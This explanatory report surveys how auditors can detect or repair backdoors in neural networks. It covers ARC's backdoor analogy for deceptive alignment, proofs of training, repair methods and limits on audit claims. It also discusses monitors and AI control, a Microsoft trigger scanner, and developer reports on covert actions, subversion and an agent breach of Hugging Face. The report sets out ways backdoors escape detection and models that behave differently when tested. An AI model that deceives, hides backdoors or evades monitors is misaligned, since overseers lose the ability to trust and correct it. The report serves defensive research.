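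Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training so that it can behave uncooperatively later. In the analogy, D is the distribution of training inputs, f is a model that always cooperates, and f* is a model that cooperates until it sees an opportunity not to. The trigger is an input that reveals the opportunity, for instance through signs that training is over. Nobody plants this backdoor, so the analogy treats the training process as the attacker.

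ARC gives a reason to think ε would be small enough for detection. If the deceptive model misbehaved on a share of training inputs much larger than 1 divided by the VC dimension, the misbehaviour would come up often in ordinary training, which would correct it. This assumes that developers increase training data in proportion to the number of parameters. Any misbehaviour that survived training would then be rare enough for a defender with unlimited computing power to win the game.

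But as ARC acknowledges, the game's rule that triggers are drawn at random from D does not hold here. A deceptive model would act when its own reasoning indicated that it was safe to do so. Its trigger might be a sign that training is over, and such signs may never occur in the training data, in which case the trigger could not be a draw from D. The voting defence relies on newly trained models behaving like the cooperative original. If ordinary training produced a deceptive model once, it may do so again, and the new models would agree with the old one on the trigger. ARC also worries that methods which favour simpler or more general models might favour deceptive ones.

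Mechanistic defences may carry over better, since they do not rely on retraining. If a detector could identify the part of a model that detects whether training is over, it could raise an alarm whenever that part became active in an unusual way. Nobody has built such a detector. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later post on ARC's website, an ARC researcher writes that this line of work has mostly been set aside for now, and that nobody has stated the hope behind it as a precise mathematical conjecture.

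ARC has proposed other versions of the game, which would limit the attacker's computing power, allow triggers that take a lot of computation to recognise, or let the defender see how the attacker built the function. Seeing how the function was built could make a large difference. In the circuit theorem, a defender who had the secret key could work out the correct answer on any input and easily spot the trigger. Hilton (2024) concludes in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, a talk on the paper, that researchers should examine the training data and watch the model during training to see when a backdoor enters it.

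## Checking how a model was made, and repairing it

No test of a finished network can show that its trainer has no backdoor key, but evidence about how the network was trained can. An auditor can also treat the model in a way that would disable any backdoor, without determining whether it has one.

### Proving that training followed the agreed procedure

The most direct check is to repeat the training. If the trainer provides the code, the data and the random seed (the number from which a computer generates its "random" choices), the auditor can rerun it and compare the weights. This takes as much computation as the original training, works only if every rounding step comes out the same, and reveals data that the trainer may want to keep private.

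A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that reveals nothing except that a statement is true. It keeps the data private and moves most of the work to the trainer. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the usual steps. The trainer publishes a commitment to the data and the weights, a short fingerprint that fixes them without revealing them. The trainer then writes each training step as a set of equations and proves that the committed numbers satisfy those equations.

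Most of the work in a network is matrix multiplication, and each entry of a matrix product is a sum. A method called the sumcheck protocol lets an auditor check a very long sum without adding it up. Suppose the trainer claims that

**Σ over all b in {0,1}^n of g(b) = v**

where g is a polynomial of degree at most 2 in each variable, and all arithmetic is modulo a large prime p. The check then runs as follows:

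1. The trainer sends a polynomial g₁ in one variable, which should be the same sum with the first variable left free.
2. The auditor checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = v and picks a random number r₁. The trainer must now prove that the sum with the first variable set to r₁ equals g₁(r₁).
3. They repeat this for each remaining variable, until only the value of g at one random point is left. The auditor checks that value against the commitment.

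If v is wrong, the trainer has to send a false g₁ to pass the first check. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree on at most two points, so the false claim goes undetected by chance in any given round with probability at most 2/p. A sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds, so if p is about 2^256, a false total passes every check with probability below 10^−75.

### Why the random numbers need checking too

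A proof that the trainer ran the agreed procedure on the agreed data does not rule out a backdoor if the proof takes the random numbers as given. The white-box backdoor for random Fourier features would pass because it enters only through those numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) list three remedies. The auditor can supply the random numbers, the trainer can prove that they were sampled correctly, or several servers can generate them jointly, as long as at least one server is honest.

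A trainer and an auditor who distrust each other can use a commitment to generate a random seed. The trainer commits to a string a, the auditor replies with a random string b, and the trainer reveals a. The seed is a XOR b, which has a 1 wherever the two strings differ. Because the trainer had to fix a before seeing b, the seed is random whatever a is. Without the commitment, the trainer could wait for b and then choose a to produce any seed they liked.

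Public sources of randomness can fill the auditor's role. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) describes a proposal to use a beacon run by NIST, the US standards institute, which publishes 512 random bits every minute. Combining several sources with XOR gives random bits as long as at least one source is truly random and the others cannot react to it.

Another option, proposed in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), is to compute the seed from the dataset. Public generators then turn the seed into the starting weights and the order of the data. The paper warns that statistical tests of whether starting weights look random are too loose to stop an attacker. Even with a seed computed this way, a trainer could try many slightly different datasets to get different seeds. With k attempts, the chance of getting a property that random weights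 have with probability q is at most kq. Retrying therefore matters if q is one in a million, but q is negligible when the property is fitting a key chosen in advance.

Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) point out in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* that existing protocols follow the whole training process from the data and a seed. Their own proof relies instead on how close the model is to the optimum. If the training objective has a single optimum, the trainer has little to gain from choosing the seed. Such a proof would not by itself expose the backdoor in random Fourier features, because the optimum there depends on the random first layer.

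A proof of training with certified random numbers shows that a model was trained honestly but not that it is safe, since honestly trained models also fail on some inputs.

### What such evidence can cover in 2026

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is harder to prove than a single answer because it runs for a long time, each step depends on the last, and it often involves randomness. The table compares four kinds of evidence. The figures for Kaizen come from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), and those for VeriLoRA come from Xia and colleagues. The other two rows describe the systems presented in *zkLLMPoT* and *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026).

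| Evidence | Models | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of full training steps (Kaizen) | VGG-11, an image classifier | About 15 minutes per step |
| Proof of low-rank fine-tuning steps (VeriLoRA) | 3–13 billion parameters | 122–249 seconds per step |
| Replay of a random 1% of steps (Training Witnesses) | 100 million–2 billion parameters | At most 19% more training time at 2 billion |
| Proof of a finished model's score (zkLLMPoT) | 1.1–13 billion parameters | 41–131 seconds per 512-token audit, for the main operations only |

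Low-rank fine-tuning keeps a model's existing weights fixed and trains a small add-on. Proving one training step takes about 1,000 times as long as running it, so 10,000 steps would take two to four weeks on one graphics processor. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports a faster system that takes 17 to 31 seconds per step. Its final proof is 4.1 megabytes, and a laptop can check it in about 0.2 seconds. But a proof of fine-tuning gives no evidence about the fixed weights, which may already contain a backdoor.

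The bank may be better placed than the buyer of a language model to check how its model was trained. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) presents the first zero-knowledge proof of training for XGBoost, which builds decision trees from tabular data and would suit a loan classifier.

For the largest models, proofs of the initial training are still a proposal. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months and slow training by less than 10%, and they list 13 open problems. Their design includes a separate proof at initialisation, when a trainer would tamper with the starting weights.

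Liu and Sharma's replay method takes much less computation because it checks only a sample of steps. A random draw decides whether to replay a step, but only after the trainer has recorded fingerprints of the weights from before and after that step. If k steps break the rules, the probability that none of them is replayed is 0.99^k, which is about 5% for 300 altered steps and 99% for one. The method is therefore good at catching undeclared data spread over many steps but much worse at catching a single direct edit of the weights.

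The record also fixes the starting weights but does not show that they are random, so the auditor still needs a certified seed. The fast version assumes that the trainer cannot tamper with an obfuscated program running on the trainer's own computer.

In Liang and colleagues' scheme, the trainer commits to the finished model, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the trainer proves the model's score on them without revealing the weights. Because the trainer commits first, it cannot adapt the model to the test. The scheme proves nothing about the training process. It is a private version of the bank's held-out test, so it can support a distributional guarantee, but a backdoored model would pass. Certifying a failure rate of one in a million takes 3 million tests, which at 131 seconds each would take more than 12 years on one processor.

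### Poisoned training data

A proof of training can be valid even if the data the trainer committed to was poisoned. Goldwasser and colleagues note that verified training suits a customer who outsources only the computation, but that a provider who also contributes expertise is much harder to check.

Kaneko's result, that a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker can learn any secret rule planted through poisoned labels, rests on a short lemma. Let V be the attacker's secret rule, with V(x) = 1 if x is a trigger, and let S be a set of m examples labelled by V. Training on S produces a model Train(S). Write B(Train(S), x) = 1 if this model shows the planted behaviour on x. If the model misses a share ε₁ of new triggers and wrongly reacts to a share ε₀ of other inputs, the lemma is that

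**h(x) = B(Train(S), x)**

is itself a learner for the secret rule, with error

**Pr[h(x) ≠ V(x)] ≤ ε₁ Pr[V(x) = 1] + ε₀ Pr[V(x) = 0]**

The bound adds up the model's two kinds of mistake, weighted by how common triggers are.

In Kaneko's experiment with an easy secret rule, Google's Gemma-2-9B reacted to 92% of new triggers and 4% of other inputs after training with 10,000 triggers. Half of the test inputs were triggers, so its error as a predictor of the rule was (8% + 4%)/2 = 6%. The defender trained the same base model to answer "yes" or "no" instead and had an error of 7%. Across all four models, attacker and defender improved together as the number of triggers grew:

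| Triggers in the training data | Accuracy of the backdoored models | Accuracy of the defenders |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49–52% | 48–54% |
| 100 | 53–62% | 51–59% |
| 1,000 | 68–83% | 67–79% |
| 10,000 | 86–94% | 85–93% |

With the hard rule, both sides stayed between 48% and 52% at every size, although the backdoored models classified 82–87% of their own training examples correctly.

Kaneko also varied the difficulty by requiring between one and ten secret phrases to appear together. To reach 95% accuracy, attacker and defender needed the same number of examples or were one step apart on a scale that roughly triples at each step. For three published attacks, whose triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a pattern of word choice, the backdoored models averaged 79–90% accuracy and the defenders 80–88%.

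All these defenders had either labelled triggers or a way to obtain them. Kaneko stresses that reconstructing a rule from examples is different from detecting that a backdoor exists, finding a first trigger or removing the behaviour. If triggers make up one in a billion ordinary inputs, a random sample of a million has a 0.1% chance of containing one, and the auditor would not know which input was the trigger.

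The lemma also does not cover backdoors that enter through random numbers, direct edits to the weights, or training inputs optimised against a secret key. A full proof of training with certified random numbers would rule out the first two, but an auditor with both results still could not rule out the third.

### Repair without detection

An auditor cannot rely on further training to remove a backdoor from a suspect model. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that any network has an equivalent version, one layer deeper and larger by at most a constant factor, that ordinary gradient-based training does not change. An auditor with white-box access could notice that the training has no effect.

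Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, found repairs that provably work for some tasks. They compare these repairs to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none. The method is random self-reduction, an idea from the 1980s. To find the answer for one input, the auditor runs the model on random inputs and combines the results.

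The simplest case is a linear function, for which f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r). Suppose the correct function is f(x) = 7x modulo 101, where x runs from 0 to 100. A dishonest trainer delivers a model M that is right everywhere except at x = 5, where it outputs 0 instead of 35. To evaluate the function at 5, the auditor draws a random number r and computes

**M(5 + r) − M(r)**

If r is 60, this is M(65) − M(60) = 51 − 16 = 35, which is correct. The result is wrong only when one of the two queries is 5, which happens when r is 0 or 5. The model is wrong on one input in 101, and the repaired answer is wrong with probability 2/101.

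The same argument works for any such model that is wrong on 1% of inputs. For a fixed x, both r and x + r are uniformly random, so each query gets a wrong answer with probability 1%. The difference between the two answers is therefore wrong with probability at most 2%. This holds for every x, including one the attacker chose, because x affects only how the two queries are related.

Repeating the calculation with t independent values of r and taking a majority vote reduces the error further. The vote can be wrong only if at least half of the t results are wrong, which has probability at most

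**(2 √(0.02 × 0.98))^t = 0.28^t**

To cover all inputs at once, the auditor draws the t values of r once and uses them for every query. The repaired model is then a fixed function. If there are N possible inputs, the probability that it is wrong on at least one of them is at most N × 0.28^t. For strings of 128 bits, added bit by bit modulo 2, N is 2^128, and 81 values of r bring this probability below one in a million. The auditor must draw these values after receiving the model, because a trainer who knew them in advance could plant errors where the repair would query the model.

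The auditor also needs evidence that the original model is wrong on at most 1% of inputs, and 299 random tests without an error provide it at 95% confidence. Together with 162 model evaluations per query, those tests then support the universal claim at practically the same confidence. Plain sampling would need about 10^39 tests. The difference comes entirely from knowing that the correct function is linear. An auditor who knows this could even discard the model and learn the function from examples, since about 130 correctly labelled random examples usually determine a linear function of 128 bits. So a repair is useful only when it takes less work than learning the function again.

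### Which functions allow this repair

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues cover three classes of function. In each case, the correct answers only have to be close to a function in the class, but the inputs must be uniformly distributed over a known set.

| Correct answers are close to | What the method repairs | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| A linear function of n real numbers | One answer at a time | Errors grow about n-fold |
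| A polynomial of degree d in n real numbers | One answer at a time | Errors grow by a factor of up to about (nd²)^d |
| A "Fourier-heavy" function of n bits | The whole model | The original model must be very accurate |

With real numbers, x + r may fall outside the allowed region, so the auditor instead picks two random points on a line through x, each uniformly distributed over the region on its own. The auditor then draws a straight line through the model's outputs at these points and extends it to x. Repeating this and taking the median removes the effect of occasional bad outputs.

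Extending the line magnifies small errors, because random points in many dimensions are usually far from x. In a 100-dimensional ball, for example, only 2^−100 of the volume lies within half a radius of the centre. To guarantee an answer within δ, the basic method needs a model accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs, where n is the number of input numbers. With 100 input numbers, an answer within 0.1 requires an accuracy of 0.00005. If the noise in the correct labels is harmless, an improved method reduces the growth in error from a factor of about n to about n^0.9 and stops the trainer from biasing the average answer. For a polynomial of degree 3 in 100 variables, the growth factor is around 700 million, ignoring constants.

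A Fourier-heavy function is a weighted sum of parity functions in which every weight is large. Each parity function depends only on whether a certain group of bits contains an odd number of ones. Shallow decision trees are one example of Fourier-heavy functions. The auditor queries the model to find the important parities, then estimates their weights from fresh, correctly labelled examples. The trainer cannot affect the result, because every sufficiently accurate model leads to the same parities. This takes polynomial time for trees of depth log n, where n is the number of input bits, whereas researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method can learn such functions from random examples alone. The model's error rate must be on the order of 1/n², or about one in 10,000 for 100 bits.

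In all three cases, the guarantee is that the repaired answer is essentially the one a clean model would give, and that this clean model does not depend on the trainer. This covers triggers that the attacker chooses, which the run-time detection theorem did not. But the clean model may be wrong. If the correct answers follow a linear rule with one genuine exception, the repair will replace the exception with the linear answer, just as it would replace a planted error. No black-box method can avoid this without further information about the exception, because the same model can be correct for one task and backdoored for another.

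Real tasks may lack the structure that the method needs. There is no known formula for deriving the right decision on one loan application from the decisions on two random ones, and it is not obvious what adding two language model prompts would mean. Applications and prompts are not uniformly distributed either. Where the structure exists, the repair needs only black-box access, so even perfect obfuscation of the weights cannot prevent it.

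### Averaging over noisy copies of an input

Smoothing asks less of the task. Instead of querying points all over the input space, the auditor adds random noise to the input many times and averages the model's answers. Let h be a model that takes d numbers and outputs a score between −1 and 1. The smoothed model is

**h̃(x) = average of h(x + t), with t drawn from a normal distribution**

where each coordinate of t has standard deviation σ. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, for any two inputs x and y,

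**|h̃(x) − h̃(y)| ≤ (3.84/σ) × distance(x, y)**

This is a universal claim because it holds for any model h, however malicious its trainer. A change much smaller than σ therefore cannot move the score far, although it can still flip a decision if the score is close to the threshold. The constant 3.84 is larger than necessary, since directly calculating how much two normal distributions overlap gives 0.8.

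The cost in accuracy depends on the task. If the correct score changes by at most L per unit of distance and inputs are uniformly distributed over some region, then

**average error of h̃ ≤ average error of h + 2Lσ√d**

For example, if a model with 10,000 input numbers has an average error of 0.01, and L = 0.001 and σ = 0.1, then the smoothed model has an average error of at most 0.03. Moving the input by a distance of up to 0.0065 changes the smoothed model's score by at most 0.25.

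That is far too little to stop the backdoor in random Fourier features. For the same number of inputs, a key that changes ten of them moves the input vector a distance of about 6.3. Limiting the effect of such a change to 0.25 would require σ to be about 97, and the bound on the extra error would be 19, or about 4 with the sharper constant. Scores between −1 and 1 can never be wrong by more than 2, so neither bound would guarantee any accuracy.

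Larger values of σ may work better in practice than these bounds suggest. Because the robustness result needs no assumption about the task, the auditor can smooth the model first and then measure its accuracy on held-out data. The average is also an estimate, and by the paper's formula, getting within 0.01 of the true average with 99% confidence takes about 106,000 evaluations of the model for each input, regardless of the network's size.

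A trainer who knows σ can plant a backdoor that uses larger changes. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe a second way to defeat smoothing, aimed at a chosen customer. The trainer makes the model wrong on every input near that customer's application, so the answers for the noisy copies are wrong and so is their average. The affected region can be such a small share of all inputs that accuracy tests miss it. Random self-reduction resists this attack because it spreads its queries over the whole input space, where most of the model's answers are correct.

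## Which audit claims survive

Four barriers limit what an auditor can certify about a neural network. They make different assumptions about the auditor and block different claims.

| Barrier | What the auditor has | Which models it concerns | What it depends on | Claim it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite sampling | Black-box access and a limited number of queries, but any amount of computing power | Every model, including typical ones | Nothing unproved | A failure rate far below 1/n from n samples |
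| Rice's theorem | White-box access and unlimited computing power | Worst-case programs | No limit on the program's running time or inputs | One procedure that settles safety for every program |
| NP-hardness | White-box access and polynomial time | Worst-case networks | P ≠ NP | A fast and always correct verdict on every network |
| Undetectable backdoors | Black-box or white-box access, usually with polynomial time | Typical products of a dishonest trainer | Cryptographic assumptions, except for the statistical result | "Nobody planted a backdoor", judged from the finished model |

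An auditor can escape some of these barriers while others remain. People who argue that nobody can verify AI safety often treat the barriers as one impossibility, and Agarwal's trilemma combines computational hardness and finite testing in this way. An auditor with a finite network's weights and unlimited computing power could run the network on every input, so the first three barriers would no longer matter. The fourth would remain, because the auditor still could not tell whether the trainer knows a backdoor key. If the bank trusts its trainer, only the fourth barrier disappears.

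Rice's theorem and NP-hardness concern only worst cases, so the program or network under audit may still be easy to check, as the aircraft collision-avoidance networks are. An auditor therefore has to work out which barriers apply to each claim.

### Failures, failure rates and regions

The claim "We found this failure" survives all four barriers. The auditor needs to report the input, the model's version and settings, and the failure test so that others can repeat the result. If the model samples its answers, the auditor should also report how often the failure occurred, because an answer that appears once in 10,000 runs may not reappear in ten runs. The claim requires no assumption about the input distribution, but it does not estimate how common failures are.

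To claim that "the failure rate on D is at most ε", an auditor needs independent draws from a named distribution D, a sample size fixed in advance, a confidence level and a failure test with a known miss rate. The auditor should also date the claim, because traffic changes. The claim does not cover inputs that someone chooses to cause a failure, or a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

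To claim "no failure in this bounded region", an auditor needs the weights, a formal rule, a sound verifier and a margin for rounding errors. The region also has to match a real danger. *Science of Safe AI* points out that research on attacks against vision systems often considers only small numerical changes to the pixels, while real disturbances include rain, fog and objects that people add to a scene. A proof about small pixel changes can therefore be valid without covering a foggy image.

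### Admitting only programs that can be checked

No procedure can certify every safe program, but a gatekeeper who decides which programs may run doesn't need one. Pérez-Acle describes the task with three sets. P contains all the safe programs, O contains the programs that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit, and A contains those it actually admits. The gatekeeper succeeds if

**O ⊆ A ⊆ P**

The first inclusion means that the gatekeeper admits every program it must, and the second means that it admits nothing unsafe. It may reject any safe program outside O. This makes the task possible, because A can be easy to check even when P is not. For example, O and A could both contain only the two-instruction programs that load a number and return it. These programs are all safe, and a checker can recognise them by their form.

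Pérez-Acle proves when such a gatekeeper can exist. If it must reach a verdict on every program, there has to be a decidable set A between O and P. If it may never reach a verdict on some programs, A only has to be confirmable. If O contains every safe program, neither kind of gatekeeper can exist for the rule "never perform the forbidden action".

Widely used systems already work this way. Linux lets users add small programs to its core through eBPF, but a verifier first has to prove that each one is safe. The verifier rejects every program it cannot prove safe, including some that are harmless, and a programmer can rewrite a rejected program in a form that the verifier accepts.

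Proof-carrying code moves the work of proving safety to the author, who supplies a proof along with the program. The recipient only has to check the proof, which is usually much easier than finding it. The method still excludes infinitely many safe programs, because no sound proof system can prove every safe program safe.

An execution budget changes the requirement instead. The Ethereum blockchain limits the computation in each transaction by charging for it in units called gas. The question is then whether the program performs the forbidden action within the budget, rather than whether it ever does. A checker can always answer this by running the program to the limit.

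Pérez-Acle measured how many safe programs a crude list excludes. He examined every machine with three, four or five states and listed only those that contained no forbidden action. The list never included an unsafe machine, but the share of safe machines it included fell from 71.9% at three states to 47.3% at five. For the secrecy requirement, a list of machines that publish nothing included 35.3% of the compliant machines at three states and 10.9% at five. Better methods exclude fewer safe programs, and his sound methods settled the safety question for 98.2% of 483,641 very short programs.

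This approach suits AI agents that write code, because the gatekeeper can check each program without certifying the model that wrote it. Even a backdoored model could then run only programs that pass the check. But the guarantee covers only the property the checker proves, so a program that provably cannot crash the operating system may still send data to the wrong person. The approach also doesn't extend to ordinary conversation, because an answer in English has no comparable formal property to prove.

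### Stopping an action and documenting a procedure

"A monitor stops this action whatever the model outputs" is a universal claim about the system around the model. The monitor intercepts the action when the model attempts it, so the auditor does not have to predict the model's behaviour. The claim needs a precise definition of the action, a single route that every such action must take, and evidence that the model cannot bypass or change the monitor.

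Suppose the bank lets its classifier approve at most 20 loans a day, none above $5,000, and sends all other applications to a loan officer. The classifier can then approve at most $100,000 in loans a day on its own, even if every application contains a trigger. None of the four barriers affects this limit, because it holds however the classifier behaves, but it doesn't guarantee that any of those approvals is correct.

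Monitors work best for actions that software can recognise, such as payments. *Science of Safe AI* notes that run-time monitoring often lacks ground truth, meaning a correct answer to compare with the model's. A monitor that looks for bad medical advice must judge content, so it is a classifier with an error rate and supports at most a distributional guarantee. The same applies when a trusted model reviews or rewrites code from an untrusted one, an arrangement known as AI control. Pérez-Acle describes the guarantees of AI control as empirical rather than universal.

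The claim "this model came from this procedure" requires a proof of training, a commitment to the data and certified random numbers. It is the only claim on the list that can rule out a key planted through the weights or the random numbers. However, it does not cover poisoned data, and nobody can yet prove it for the largest models.

### A scan that finds no backdoor

Buyers who download a model usually have no proof of how its trainer made it, so they may scan the finished model for known types of backdoor. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present a scanner that they developed at Microsoft for language models. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorise training examples, including the poisoned examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner works in four steps:

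1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs under different sampling settings. Some outputs may reproduce poisoned examples, trigger included.
2. It looks for strings that recur across the outputs.
3. It scores pieces of these strings as possible triggers. A high-scoring piece makes the model's output more predictable and unlike its normal answer, while the rest of the prompt draws little information from it.
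4. It adds each of the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and flags the model if any candidate changes its behaviour enough.

In tests on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, the scanner detected 36 of the 41 that repeated a fixed hostile sentence when given the trigger, and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

These samples are small. Five misses in 41 models would give a 95% upper bound of 24% on the miss rate if the models were independent. But they share one trigger, and many differ only in the random seed or the fine-tuning method, so the true uncertainty is larger. The scanner had no false positives on 13 clean models, which gives a 95% upper bound of 21% on the false-positive rate. Microsoft says the scanner maintains a low false-positive rate, according to The Hacker News, but this test alone cannot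 rule out a rate of one in five.

A clean scan can still be useful evidence. Suppose 1% of the models in a public repository contain a backdoor of the tested kind. If the scanner misses 12% of those and raises no false alarms, a clean result lowers the probability of such a backdoor from 1% to about 0.12%. If the backdoor were computationally undetectable, a clean result would leave the probability at practically 1%.

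A positive result is stronger because the scanner also outputs a working trigger. Anyone can add the trigger to a prompt and see the model's behavior change, so the auditor can report a specific failure. The reconstructed trigger doesn't have to be exact. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

The scanner works without advance knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour, but its last step uses one score for fixed outputs and another for insecure code. An auditor looking for any other kind of behaviour would need a suitable score. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they tested mainly fixed triggers, that an attacker could train a model to ignore approximate triggers, and that their method offers no formal guarantee. The method also assumes that the model learned its backdoor from poisoned examples,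 which it can then leak. A trainer who tampers with the random numbers instead leaves no such examples to find.

Triggers that depend on meaning are another likely gap. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to prompts that express an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 sampled outputs related to the backdoor, and that one would not have activated it. The experiment tested only the leakage step, with a single sampling setting, so it shows a weakness in the scanner's premise but does not measure how often the full scanner would miss such backdoors.

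An auditor can report that a named scanner found no backdoor with a fixed trigger and one of the two tested behaviours, and that the scanner missed six of 47 such backdoors in testing. These results do not establish that the model has no backdoor.

### The universal claim itself

To certify that "this model never misbehaves", an auditor needs a closed input space, a formal failure test that captures every kind of misbehaviour, and a proof that covers every input on the deployed hardware. For a small network with a few numerical inputs, an auditor can come close by replacing "misbehaves" with a precise rule. For a current language model, none of the three requirements is fully met. An auditor asked to certify this claim should replace it with narrower claims from the list.

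### What developers and auditors stated in 2025 and 2026

Most recent statements about leading models are neither universal safety claims nor distributional guarantees. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes tests, built with Apollo Research, for covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts task-relevant information. After OpenAI trained its o3 model to reason about written rules against such behaviour, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI adds that rare but serious failures remained and that the models' growing ability to recognise tests may have affected the results.

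METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. In November 2026, OpenAI named four claims that Apollo would assess. The blogger thezvi quotes them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The claims, which are not findings, concern subversion, here meaning that a model covertly works against its developer's intentions.

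| Statement | Stated by | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% | OpenAI | Distributional in form | It gives a rate on chosen tests, but no upper bound for deployment |
| "No evidence" that deployed models could suddenly begin harmful scheming | OpenAI | Neither | It reports a lack of evidence and gives no bound |
| Catastrophic risk is very low | Anthropic, reviewed by METR | Neither | It is a judgement without a stated distribution or number |
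| "Training did not incentivize subversion" | OpenAI, quoted by thezvi | Neither | It concerns the training procedure |
| "Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion" | OpenAI, quoted by thezvi | Neither | It describes the outcome of a search |
| "Models have not attempted subversion during internal use" | OpenAI, quoted by thezvi | Universal, but only about past use | One recorded attempt would refute it |
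| "Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable" | OpenAI, quoted by thezvi | Universal in form | It covers all such reasoning, but states no detector or input space |

An audit claim that is neither universal nor distributional can still be informative. For example, evidence that training rewarded subversion would be a reason not to deploy a model, even if nobody had seen it misbehave. But "very low" in such a claim is not a measured failure rate.

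Some assessments define their scope more precisely. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with an assessment window of 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models at the time. Because the window closed in March, the findings do not automatically apply to a model from April.

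### What the access terms allow

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish all the information relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors or competitors. Instead, Anthropic shows the information to evaluators, who publish their evidence and conclusions. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question.

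Customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture remain off limits. "Employee-like" access is therefore less than white-box access as the theorems define it. Without the architecture, an auditor cannot run an exact verifier or replay the training.

Redactions also limit what readers can check. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR disclosed this and listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement on the redacted parts, whereas they could check a failing input or a formal proof themselves.

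OpenAI's terms vary between assessors. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, names Apollo, METR, and the AI research organisations Transluce and Goodfire. As thezvi reports, Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, while METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo may publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may also disclose when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

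Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a planned six-week study of how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Any bound on a failure rate depends on which failures a test misses, and such a study could identify them.

Critics consider the assessors' access to OpenAI too narrow. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that assessors may ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI may withhold information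 from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property.

How much these restrictions matter depends on the claim. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's hope that assessors will "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". Restricted access makes failures harder to find, but any failure an assessor finds remains valid. A claim that something never happened is less secure, because a withheld record could contain a counterexample. If the developer chooses which records to share, the failure rate in those records may differ from the rate across all use. An auditor who wants a distributional guarantee should draw records at random from a complete log.

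Even complete records may be too long for people to read. Mother Jones describes an earlier outside investigation of OpenAI, after OpenAI's agents breached the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The investigators had six days on site and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. If such a review found no further incidents, interpreting that result would require an estimate of how many incidents the agents miss.

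### Proof or statistics

According to *Science of Safe AI*, engineers of control systems for aircraft and robots traditionally define a set of safe states and guarantee that the system stays within it under normal conditions. Medicine relies on clinical trials and statistical validation. Auditors of neural networks can draw on both approaches, but researchers disagree about how much assurance each can provide.

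A proof covers every input within its scope, including inputs that an attacker chooses or that no tester has thought of. It needs no forecast of future traffic, and others can check it without trusting whoever produced it. However, many important properties have no formal definition. This is a deeper objection to proof than the common one that verifiers cannot handle large models, a problem that better tools may reduce. *Science of Safe AI* notes that formal verification often cannot deal with properties that depend on meaning. For example, nobody has formally defined harmful advice, so even an infinitely fast verifier would have no rule to check.

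Statistical assurance avoids this problem because the failure test can be a human judgement, and it works on a deployed system of any size. The strongest objection is that the result depends on D, so it gives the bank no protection against customers who bought the hidden change. Dependence on D is also a problem, though a milder one, when nobody is acting dishonestly. *Science of Safe AI* warns that each new patient may differ from the data on which developers trained a medical system.

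Whether a statistical guarantee or a proof is more useful depends on how the harm arises. If it comes from many ordinary mistakes, such as wrongly refused loans, the average matters, and auditors can measure it directly with statistics. If a single deliberately chosen input could cause serious harm through an action that software can recognise, such as a large payment, a proof about the monitor that checks for that action is more useful than any failure rate.

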